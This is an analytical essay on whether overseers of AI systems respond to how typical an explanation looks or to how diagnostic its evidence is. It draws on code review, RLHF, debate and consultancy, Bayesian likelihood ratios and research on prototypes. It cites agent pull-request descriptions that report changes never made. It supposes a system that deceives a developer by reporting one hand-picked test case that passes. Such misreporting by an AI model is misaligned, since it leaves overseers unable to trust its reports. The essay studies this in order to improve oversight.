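# Typicality and Diagnosticity in the Evidence People Accept from AI Systems

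## The question and the settings in which it arises

An overseer of an AI system is whoever decides whether to accept what the system produces, usually a person but sometimes another AI model. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program to calculate the holiday pay owed to each employee. The system returns several hundred lines of code with an explanation at the top. The explanation states the program's purpose, goes through its parts in order, mentions awkward cases such as employees who went from full-time to part-time mid-year, and ends by reporting that all the tests pass. It reads like every good explanation the developer in charge has seen, and the developer now has to decide whether the program is correct.

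The explanation looks right because it has the parts, order and tone that good explanations usually have. This is evidence of typicality, which is how closely an item resembles the usual members of its category. But a system that had got the part-time rule wrong could have written the same explanation, including the reassuring paragraph about part-time staff. Suppose the developer picks three employees who changed their hours, works out their pay by hand, and finds that the program gives the same figures to the penny. A program with the wrong rule would be unlikely to produce matching figures. The match therefore has high diagnosticity, which means that it discriminates strongly between the hypotheses that the program is correct and that it is wrong. The usual measure of diagnosticity is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under each hypothesis.

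Does the overseer respond to the explanation's resemblance to good explanations, or to features that a wrong program would be unlikely to have? The two can coincide. When a human colleague writes the explanation, a careful one may well be a sign of careful work, since both take effort. A language model can easily produce tidy prose whether or not the program works, so a careful explanation from a model is probably weaker evidence, though how much weaker is an empirical question.

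Programmers face versions of this case at work. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which contains the changed code and a written description, and a reviewer decides whether to accept it. There is a familiar picture of what a good description contains, which psychologists would call a prototype. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) derives eight recommended elements from published guidelines, including the purpose of the change and an explanation of the code. AI coding agents now write both the code and the description. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) point out that reviewers have to rely on the description to understand the change and assess whether it is correct. They ran a rough automatic score over 23,247 pull requests from five agents, and it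 flagged only 406 (1.7%) for a bad mismatch between description and code. But when they sorted faulty descriptions by hand, the most common fault was describing changes that the agent had never made, and a description can do this while containing all eight elements.

### Why overseers cannot just check the answer

Often they lack the time. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. AI writes code faster than people can review it, and the reviewer's role there is shifting towards high-level concerns such as design and intent. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.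 In the same survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, which makes the overseer an AI judge. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the answers.)

More time would not always help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, note that an answer may be too hard for a person to understand unaided, or may contain a flaw too subtle for that person to detect. In their example, a person would need to be roughly as strong as a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of a move it recommends. In other cases the overseer has not seen the relevant facts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, expect this to become more common, because language models draw on far more information than any individual supervisor knows.

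A computer can check some answers mechanically, by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with a reference answer or by running a program against a set of tests. Such a check covers only what its author thought of. If the tests for the holiday-pay program include no part-time employees, a program that gets every part-time employee wrong can still pass. Much other work has no mechanical check at all. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of summarising long documents, open-ended research and judgments that involve subjective trade-offs. For this work, the overseer depends on whatever comes with the answer.

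### Ratings that train a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), overseers' judgments shape the model itself, so they affect everything it writes afterwards. Outside training, an overseer who rejects a bad program affects only that program.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked sets of between four and nine answers to the same request from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer to a request a single number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer. In the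 last step, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them in place of human raters, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The comparison can be elaborate. For the dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people independently compared each pair of answers, rated one as anywhere from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other, and justified the rating in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but not consult a language model.

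Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people (and AI models) find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert also notes that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. RLHF has since become one of many parts of training. By 2026, developers put leading models through many rounds of training, some of which use automatic checks instead of ratings, and AI models supply some of the feedback.

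The rater's reasons matter because the reward model learns from the choices alone. Suppose that raters compare many pairs of holiday-pay programs, cannot tell which ones calculate correctly, and so prefer those with the most familiar-looking explanations. The reward model then learns to score familiar-looking explanations highly, and the optimisation step produces more of them. Michael and colleagues argue that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. This argument does not settle whether raters are in fact this easy to satisfy.

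### Explanations and reasoning texts

The question also arises outside training, when a person wants to know whether to believe a system's answer. The system's explanation may be a justification written after the answer, or a chain of thought, in which the system writes out its steps before answering. Readers do not always see the chain of thought. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, for instance, the judge reads only the response that follows it.

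Either kind of text can be convincing without showing how the system arrived at its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper describes a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes an explanation for it. That explanation may well convince people because it imitates text they find convincing, but nothing ensures that it reflects what the first component did.

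Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility immediately, but its faithfulness is much harder to judge because nobody can directly observe the process it is supposed to report. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favors plausibility in their explanations, and that most evaluations of these explanations have also measured plausibility.

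### Debate and consultancy

An explanation usually comes from the party whose work is in question, but debate adds an opponent. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

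They illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge favours Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can weigh the point once somebody raises it. Similarly, an opponent in the holiday-pay case could name one employee for whom the program gives the wrong figure, and the developer could check that figure in a few minutes without reading the rest of the code.

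All this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the judge must also recognise a flaw as one for exposing it to be useful. An opponent can also raise a bogus objection in the same confident tone as a real one, and a judge who goes by tone will not notice the difference.

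Researchers test whether the opponent helps by comparing debate with a baseline, usually consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, the judge hears from a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one of two possible answers and responds to the judge's questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time. In Michael and colleagues' version, the question concerned a short story that the experts had read and the judge had not, so the judge had to rely on the arguments and on short quotations that the experts chose to reveal. They used both humans and an AI model as experts. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI models as the experts and fixed the number of rounds in advance.

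Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which a single unreliable expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer to a person who cannot check it. The consultant is deliberately dishonest whenever that answer is false. This setup also isolates the present question rather well, because the consultant makes the best available case for either answer, and the judge therefore learns almost nothing from seeing a good-looking case. Any difference between the evidence a consultant can produce for a true answer and for a false one can help the judge.

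More recent work often drops the assigned sides. Kenton and colleagues study a version in which one player writes a solution to a maths problem, a critic looks for errors in it, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the final answer is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) places debate within scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

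### Evidence of what?

The developer with the holiday-pay program might want to know whether the program is correct, whether the explanation reports what really led the system to write it that way, or whether the program is helpful, meaning that the payroll office can use it. An observation can be diagnostic of one of these but provide very little evidence about the others.

The three hand-calculated figures are good evidence that the program is correct, but poor evidence about the explanation. Suppose the system explains that it took the part-time rule from the company's policy document, when it actually reproduced a common rule that happens to agree with the policy. The program is correct, and the explanation is convincing but unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation may be plausible and objectively correct even though the model reached the same conclusion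 in a different way. The developer could test for this by changing the rule in the policy document and asking for the program again. An unchanged program would be strong evidence against the explanation, but almost no evidence against the original program.

The same separation applies to pull requests. If a description mentions new tests but the agent changed no test files, part of the description is false. Gong and colleagues give this kind of mismatch the most weight in their score because it is concrete. But a description can match its code exactly while the code is wrong. Plausibility guarantees even less, since *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation was faithful. In some settings the explanation matters in its own right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a court that uses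 a model to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. The judge takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Helpfulness is most easily confused with correctness, because raters often judge both at once. Ouyang and colleagues defined them separately for their raters. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, in clear language and without rambling, while a truthful one contains accurate information and does not mislead. Raters were told to put truthfulness first for most tasks in the final evaluations, but to put helpfulness first for the training data, so the choices that trained the reward model were mainly evidence about helpfulness. *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series as *HelpSteer3-Preference*, also separates helpfulness and correctness, rating each on a five-point scale.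 Under the later guidelines from Wang and colleagues, raters base their preference mainly on overall helpfulness and then on correctness. Those who rate code also consider whether it has enough comments and follows established coding styles.

Comments and a conventional style make a program easier to use and maintain, so a rater judging helpfulness can reasonably prefer the better-commented of two holiday-pay programs. But it would be a mistake to treat the comments as a sign that the program calculates part-time employees' holiday pay correctly. A rater's preference for tidy, familiar-looking work could reflect either kind of judgment. Telling which requires knowing what the rater was trying to judge and whether the tidier program was also more likely to be correct.

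## Diagnosticity: when an observation favours one hypothesis over another

A tidy explanation is evidence that a program is correct only if correct programs have tidy explanations more often than wrong ones do. If 95% of correct programs have tidy explanations and only 20% of wrong ones do, tidiness is good evidence of correctness. If 95% of wrong programs have them too, tidiness is no evidence of correctness.

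Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how to combine the two. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 90% means odds of 9. If E is the observation, the theorem becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

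likelihood ratio = P(E | correct) ÷ P(E | wrong)

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, the posterior odds are the odds after it, and P(E | correct) is the probability of observing E if the program is correct. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the program is correct, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them alone. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi, in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, treat diagnosticity as the distance of this ratio from 1. (Their title refers to experiments on whether people ask for the bottom half of the fraction.)

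Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes many observations easier to combine, because we can add instead of multiply. The statistician I. J. Good, who was Alan Turing's statistical assistant during the Second World War, called this logarithm the weight of evidence. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, credits Turing with giving it a unit. A factor of 10 is one ban, named after Banbury, where printers produced the sheets the codebreakers used to add up their evidence. A tenth of a ban is a deciban. Doubling the odds takes about 3 decibans, and multiplying them by 20 takes about 13.

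I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive intuitively. The blog post *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* points out that this is an empirical claim about people, and that Turing had only the codebreakers' experience to support it.

### A worked example

The figures in this version of the holiday-pay example are invented. The developer initially thinks the program is as likely to be correct as wrong. Feature T is a clear layout and the usual vocabulary, which appear in 95% of explanations of correct programs and 90% of explanations of wrong ones. Feature D is a report of what the program pays in one unusual case, such as an employee who went part-time in mid-June, that matches the figure the developer works out by hand. D appears in 60% of explanations of correct programs and 5% of explanations of wrong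 ones.

With 100 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, T would appear in 185 of the 200 explanations, and 95 of those 185 (51%) would belong to correct programs. D would appear in only 65, but 60 of those (92%) would belong to correct programs.

| Observation | If correct | If wrong | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Probability of a correct program, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T present | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | +0.2 | 51% |
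| T absent | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | −3.0 | 33% |
| D present | 60% | 5% | 12 | +10.8 | 92% |
| D absent | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | −3.8 | 30% |

D is considerably less common than T among correct programs, so it is less useful for describing what a correct program's explanation usually looks like, but it is far better evidence that a program is correct. The developer would need about 46 independent features like T to match one D. T's weight is below the smallest change that Good thought anyone could perceive, so a developer who feels noticeably reassured by the layout is probably overreacting.

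The rows for absent features are easy to forget. Wrong programs lack D much more often than correct ones do, so an explanation without D should lower the developer's confidence that the program is correct from 50% to about 30%. T is more informative when it is missing than when it is present, because a messy explanation halves the odds that the program is correct, while a tidy one barely changes them. This seldom helps, because only 15 of the 200 explanations are messy.

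The developer can also work out in advance which feature is worth looking for, by calculating the average weight of evidence that looking for each would yield. Turing evaluated a codebreaking procedure this way before running it. If the program is correct, looking for D yields 10.8 decibans in 60% of cases and −3.8 in the other 40%, for an average of about 5 decibans in favour of the truth. Looking for T yields an average of 0.07 decibans.

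### The law of likelihood, and why it does not tell anyone what to believe

The "law of likelihood", as stated in Titelbaum (2022), *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, holds that evidence favours one hypothesis over another if and only if the evidence is more probable under the first, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so. The philosopher Ian Hacking made the likelihood ratio into this general principle in 1965, and the statistician Richard Royall later became the principle's best-known defender.

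The law concerns the comparison between two hypotheses, and evidence can strongly favour a hypothesis that remains very improbable. Titelbaum's example is a medical test whose positive result multiplies the odds of a disease by 9. A doctor who thought the disease 50% likely before the test should think it 90% likely afterwards, but one who started at 1 in 1,000 should end at under 1%. Likewise, if the AI system gets only one program in a hundred right on tasks like this, finding D raises the probability that this program is correct from 1% to 11%, and the developer should still reject it. If the system gets 95% of such programs right, this one is still 89% likely to be correct when D is missing.

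Royall distinguished three questions about an observation: what to believe now, what to do now, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis over another. The law of likelihood applies only to the third. Two overseers with different experience of a system can therefore agree on how strong the evidence D is, while one accepts the program and the other sends it back.

### Harder cases

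Sometimes the evidence is improbable whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose the explanation mentions that two clauses of the company's policy document contradict each other, and the developer finds that they do. Perhaps 2% of explanations of correct programs contain something like this, against 0.1% of explanations of wrong ones. The ratio is still 20, and the posterior is 95%. Crupi and colleagues point out that evidence can strongly support a hypothesis under which it is improbable, provided that it is even less probable under the alternative. In legal cases both probabilities are usually tiny, and Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, suggests that people will find it easier to judge the ratio directly than to estimate each probability.

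A feature that is common in explanations of wrong programs can give an overseer little reassurance, however common it is in explanations of correct ones. If it appears in 90% of explanations of wrong programs, its ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, because it can appear in at most 100% of explanations of correct programs. Its absence could still be decisive, because if every explanation of a correct program had the feature, a program whose explanation lacked it would have to be wrong.

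The choice of alternative hypothesis is a bigger problem. The 5% figure for D averages over every way a program can be wrong. Suppose 98% of wrong programs are honest mistakes, and the other 2% come with explanations the system wrote to deceive the developer. D might appear in 4% of the honest cases but 54% of the deceptive ones, which still averages to 5% overall. It would be more common in the deceptive cases because a deceiver would choose an unusual case that the program happens to get right. D then favours a correct program over an honest mistake by a factor of 15, but over a deliberate deception by a factor of only 1.1, so it should give a developer who is worried about deception very little reassurance.

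The overall ratio of 12 also depends on how common deception is. If half of all wrong programs were deceptive, the ratio would fall to about 2 for the same explanation. Training a model on approved explanations could change these proportions too.

Statisticians call "the program is wrong" a composite hypothesis, because it covers several possibilities that make different predictions. Averaging those predictions requires a prior probability for each possibility. Good notes that, outside the simplest cases, only Bayesians regard the ratio as meaningful, because they are willing to assign such probabilities. Royall declined to apply the law to composite hypotheses. Sometimes the averaging is hopeless, as with the hypothesis that general relativity is false. Titelbaum observes that it is unclear what this hypothesis would imply about an experiment's result, since that depends on which theory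 is true instead.

Finally, two strong pieces of evidence may add little to each other. Suppose the explanation also includes the pay of a second employee, who went part-time a week after the first, and that this report has a ratio of 12 on its own. If the two reports were independent among correct programs and also among wrong ones, the developer could multiply the ratios to get 144, for a posterior of over 99%. But a program that gets the first employee right will probably get the second right in the same way. If the second report appears in 90% of the correct cases that already have the first, and in 75% of the wrong ones, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The combined ratio is then 14.4 and the posterior is 94%. Good's rule for adding weights of evidence likewise requires the second piece's weight to be calculated given the first. For the same reason, a developer should not expect to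 find 46 independent features like T, since headings, vocabulary and a confident tone tend to occur together.

### The objection from constructed alternatives

If the strength of evidence depends on the alternative hypothesis, it matters who chooses that alternative and when. The law of likelihood allows anyone to look at the evidence first and then invent a hypothesis to fit it. The statistician George Barnard remarked in 1972 that there is always the rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (Mayo, 2018) makes this its main objection to the law.

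Royall gave the standard example. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards, turns over the top one, and finds the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, and 1 in 52 if the deck is normal. Under the law of likelihood, the card is therefore evidence for the trick deck over the normal one by a factor of 52, which is much stronger than D. Any other card would have favoured a deck made up entirely of that card by the same factor. So when the deck is normal, whichever card is drawn will be strong evidence for a false hypothesis.

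An overseer can dismiss any explanation in the same way. After seeing D, a suspicious developer might propose that the system intended to deceive and was certain to choose that particular employee as its example. D has a probability of 100% under this hypothesis and 60% if the program is correct, so it now counts in favour of deception.

Royall accepted the result about the cards and denied that it was a problem. In Royall's view, people who find it absurd are confusing evidence with belief, since the ace favours the trick deck, but not by enough to overcome how improbable that deck was to begin with. Titelbaum adds that, under the law, the ace is never evidence against the normal deck in isolation. For example, the ace favours the normal deck over a deck containing only kings.

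The Bayesian version of this reply is stronger, I think it is fair to say, because it shows where the apparent evidence goes.

Suppose the prior probability of some trick deck is 1%, spread equally over the 52 kinds. The ace rules out 51 kinds and makes the remaining one 52 times more probable relative to a normal deck. These effects cancel, so the total probability of a trick deck is still 1%, although the card shows which kind it would be. Similarly, if a deceiver could have chosen any of 50 employees, the hypothesis that it was bound to choose this one should get only a fiftieth of the prior probability of deception.

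Mayo gives three answers to this appeal to priors. First, the same hypothesis can be predicted in advance or made up afterwards. Its prior is the same either way, but the evidence seems to support it less well in the second case. Second, made-up stories are often very convincing, so people will not give them the low priors that the appeal requires. Mayo cites medical journals that let researchers change the outcome they were measuring after seeing the data, and whose editors trusted their own judgment about when this was acceptable. Third, the fault lies in a test that had little chance of exposing an error, not in the hypothesis having a low prior.

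Other defenders of likelihood deny that the constructed hypothesis is a legitimate competitor. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) argues that it seems to be one only when someone misunderstands the principle's scope or specifies the statistical model badly. In the comments on Mayo's blog post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Michael Lew similarly argued that likelihoods are comparable only within a single model, and that the hypothesis that everything had to happen as it did belongs to a different one. Another commenter asked what stops anyone from enlarging the model to include both hypotheses. Limiting comparisons to one model seems a weaker reply than the Bayesian one, since an overseer who suspects deception has no agreed model to stay within.

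Mayo's worry about weak tests matters for overseers, but a likelihood ratio can account for it if the overseer includes how the evidence was selected. Suppose a wrong program has a 5% chance of getting any given unusual case right, while a correct program always does. If the developer chooses the case, a correct result has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the program being correct. If the system privately tries 20 cases and reports one that worked, it will find one about 64% of the time even if the program is wrong (assuming the cases are independent), so the ratio falls to about 1.6, though the report may look identical.

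Fixing the alternative in advance also limits the risk of strong evidence for a false hypothesis. Mayo cites the statistician Leonard Savage's result that, when two specific hypotheses are chosen beforehand, the probability that the evidence favours the false one by more than a factor of r is less than 1 in r. Mayo adds that this protection weakens as the number of hypotheses grows.

### Other measures of support

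The likelihood ratio is not the only measure of evidential support. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, list eight measures and give a numerical case in which each produces a different ranking. One of them, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, subtracts the two likelihoods instead of dividing them. On this measure D scores 0.55, T (the tidy layout) scores 0.05, and the remark about contradictory clauses scores 0.019. The remark ranks below the layout, even though it would raise the developer's confidence to 95% and the layout would raise it only to 51%.

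Another measure is the rise in probability from prior to posterior. For a single hypothesis with a fixed prior, it ranks observations in the same order as the likelihood ratio, but the two can disagree when priors differ. D adds 42 percentage points for a developer who starts at 50% and fewer than 5 for one who starts at 95%, although the ratio is 12 in both cases. Good objects that this measure treats a rise from 50% to 75% as equal to a rise from 75% to certainty.

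Comparing likelihoods can also seem to give the wrong answer. Titelbaum discusses an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, in which someone draws a card from a normal deck and reports that it is a spade. The report is certain if the card is the ace of spades and has a probability of one half if the card is black, so the law of likelihood favours the ace. But a spade has to be black, and only one spade in thirteen is the ace. Comparing each hypothesis with its own negation gives the sensible answer, with a likelihood ratio of 4.25 for the ace and an infinite ratio for black. "Correct" and "wrong" are already each other's negations, so this conflict does not arise for the developer.

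There is no generally accepted measure of diagnosticity. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only good candidate if distances between scores are to be meaningful, as they are on a thermometer. Broessel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, shows that no single measure makes all the important arguments in Bayesian confirmation theory valid. The likelihood ratio is practical for an overseer deciding between "correct" and "wrong" from a known prior, because multiplying the prior odds by it gives the updated odds.

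## Typicality and representativeness, and how they differ from diagnosticity

A likelihood ratio always involves a rival hypothesis, but typicality doesn't seem to, because people can judge how good an example something is of a category without thinking about any other category. Most people would say a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio is. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that many everyday categories have a prototype, or clearest case, and that their other members range from good examples to poor ones. The traditional view of categories has trouble explaining this range, because it treats anything with all of a category's required features as a full member.

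Researchers measure typicality by asking people to rate it. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, used ratings from 1 to 7 of how well an item fits someone's "idea or image" of the category. In their instructions, they gave the example that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which you would prefer to own.

### What makes something typical

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that things we call by one name may be like members of a family, each sharing features with some of the others but with no feature common to all. Rosch and Mervis turned this idea into a score. They gave each of 400 students six everyday items, such as an apple or a bus, and a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Together the students covered 20 items in each of six categories. Each attribute earned one point for every item in the category that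 had it. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' points, so an apple scored highly if its attributes were common among fruit.

Ranking the items by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by typicality, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Almost no attribute belonged to all 20 items in a category, but the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had 2. Rosch and Mervis suspect that people feel sure all members of a category share many features because they are thinking of the best examples.

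Typicality also predicts how people use a category. When Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings, students made fewer errors in learning the strings with high family resemblance, and classified them faster even after practice. For *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and did so again in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items like bookends, and often contradicted their own earlier answers. If explanations of computer programs are anything like furniture, overseers will be quickest and most consistent about the ones that look most like good explanations, whether or not the programs work. (Nobody in these studies judged explanations, so this is a guess.)

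### Common features and telling features

"You eat it" is true of every fruit, so the probability of the feature given the category is 100%. It is also true of bread, cheese and carrots, so learning that you eat something does little to show that it is a fruit. The probability of the category given the feature is called the feature's cue validity. Rosch and Mervis define it as how often the feature occurs in the category, divided by how often it occurs in all the relevant categories together:

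cue validity = P(category | feature) = P(feature | category) × P(category) ÷ P(feature)

This is a posterior probability, so it depends both on the likelihood ratio and on how common the category is.

An overseer wants to know the probability that a program is correct given its explanation's features, which is a cue validity. Family resemblance adds up how common an item's features are within the category, which is much closer to the probability of the features given that the program is correct. If typicality were only family resemblance, an overseer who relied on it would ignore how common those features are among wrong programs.

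### Typical things are also distinctive

Rosch and Mervis predicted that the most typical members of a category would also have the least in common with rival categories. To identify these rivals, they asked students what else an object might be if it was not a chair, or not a car, but something very close. The students usually answered sofa, stool or cushion for the chair, and truck, bus or motorcycle for the car. The more typical a picture of a chair was, the fewer attributes it shared with the rivals, with a correlation of −0.67. For cars the correlation was −0.86.

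The most distinctive chairs also have the most in common with other chairs, so chairs and cars cannot be used to test whether distinctiveness itself makes things seem typical. One version of the letter-string experiment tested this by giving every string in a category the same family resemblance and varying only how many of its letters, from none to five, also appeared in the rival category. Students ranked the six strings for typicality, with 6 as the most typical. Those with the least overlap averaged 5.3 and those with the most averaged 1.8. The strings with the most overlap were also harder to learn, with 12.6 errors against 7.1. The experiment was small, with 20 students spread over two versions, but the effect is large.

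Rated typicality already contains some diagnosticity. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch describes prototypes as having the attributes most representative of things inside the category and least representative of things outside it. Rosch's explanation is that features in the world come in bundles, as wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, and that people form categories that follow these bundles. Features that are common inside a category therefore tend to be rare outside it.

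This helps overseers only if the prototype formed by contrast with the right alternative. The prototype of a chair distinguishes chairs from sofas and stools, and the prototype of a good explanation presumably distinguishes it from the bad explanations people have seen, which are confused, incomplete or curt. The developer checking a holiday-pay program needs features that distinguish explanations of correct programs from clear, complete explanations of wrong ones, and a prototype formed by contrast with sloppy writing may have none. Features that used to occur together may also no longer do so, since a language model can write careful prose without doing careful work.

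### Representativeness

In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people often judge how probable something is by how representative it is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, connect this idea with research like Rosch's. If people store knowledge as prototypes, they would naturally judge an event's probability by how well it fits one. Representativeness is the degree of correspondence between an outcome and a model, which might be a category, a person, a coin or the world economy. This correspondence is often similarity, but not always. An act can be representative of someone because that person seems disposed to do it, although an act does not resemble a person.

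Common things are usually more representative than rare ones. An important exception is that people can find one attribute more representative than another even when they think it is less frequent. Tversky and Kahneman asked 105 people which is more representative for a Hollywood actress, "to be divorced more than 4 times" or "to vote Democratic", and 65% chose the divorces. In a different group of 102 people, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have been divorced more than four times.

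Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that an attribute is representative of a class if it is very diagnostic, meaning much more frequent in that class than in a relevant reference class. They relied on the stereotype of actresses rather than measured divorce rates, so the diagnosticity here is what people believe it to be. As an invented example, if 5% of actresses and 0.5% of other women have divorced more than four times, the likelihood ratio is 10. If 60% of actresses and 50% of other women vote Democratic, it is 1.2.

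Most people made no mistake here. They answered each question as asked, and their judgments of representativeness differed from their judgments of frequency.

A second exception involves no rival group. Of 105 Stanford undergraduates, 68% thought it more representative for a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. In another group, 78% said that more of these students weigh over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125. The one-pound range is more representative because it is close to the average, which is typicality in the ordinary sense. Tversky and Kahneman therefore use "representative" both for what is close to a category's average and for what distinguishes the category from others.

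### Two things "judging by representativeness" could mean

The claim that people judge by representativeness is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that people judge by resemblance, accepting an explanation because it looks like good explanations. *Typicality and reasoning fallacies* reads the theory this way and predicts that the more typical someone is of a category, the more likely people will think that person is to belong to it. The claim could also mean that people judge by something like a likelihood ratio and neglect base rates, which are how common the hypotheses were to begin with.

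These are very different faults in an overseer. An overseer who judges by resemblance will be reassured by familiar features even when many wrong programs share them, and will give little weight to a rare but diagnostic detail. One who relies on the likelihood ratio alone will notice that detail and discount the familiar features, but will forget the system's track record. This overseer will therefore trust favorable evidence too much when the system is nearly always wrong, and unfavorable evidence too much when it is nearly always right.

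The most famous experiment in this literature does not separate typicality from diagnosticity. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. When 88 students were asked how much Linda resembles the typical member of various groups, 85% ranked her as more like a feminist than a feminist bank teller, and more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This ranking is reasonable, but most people also rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In one direct comparison, 85% of 142 students made this error.

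Resemblance explains why people often say Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, since she is more like a feminist bank teller. Comparing likelihoods explains it equally well. Suppose there are 100 bank tellers, of whom 10 are feminists, and Linda's description fits 5 of the feminists and 5 of the other 90. It fits half of the feminist bank tellers and only a tenth of bank tellers overall, so the description is five times as probable if Linda is a feminist bank teller. But only 5 of the 10 tellers it fits are feminists, so "bank teller" is still twice as probable as "feminist bank teller". Someone who compared the half with the tenth and forgot how many people each group contains would give the popular wrong answer.

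Tversky and Kahneman considered whether people report the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis instead of the reverse. They say this may be somewhat plausible for the Linda problem, but reject it for another of their experiments. In October 1980 they asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, would reach the 1981 final. About 72% thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Here the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis would be the chance that Borg reached the final given how the final went, which makes no sense.

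That does seem to rule out a simple reversal. It less clearly rules out a likelihood ratio, because people could be treating the result as the evidence and Borg's strength as the hypothesis. People expect a comeback win from a set down much more from a champion than from an ordinary finalist, while they expect a first-set loss, if anything, more from the ordinary finalist.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complained that heuristics like representativeness were so loosely defined that they could explain almost anything after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, reply that representativeness does not have to be defined in advance, because researchers can measure it by asking people. When one group ranks occupations by how well a person fits the stereotype of each, and another ranks them by how likely the person is to work in each, the two rankings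 are nearly identical. This is strong evidence that judgments of probability follow judgments of representativeness, but it does not show what determines how representative something seems.

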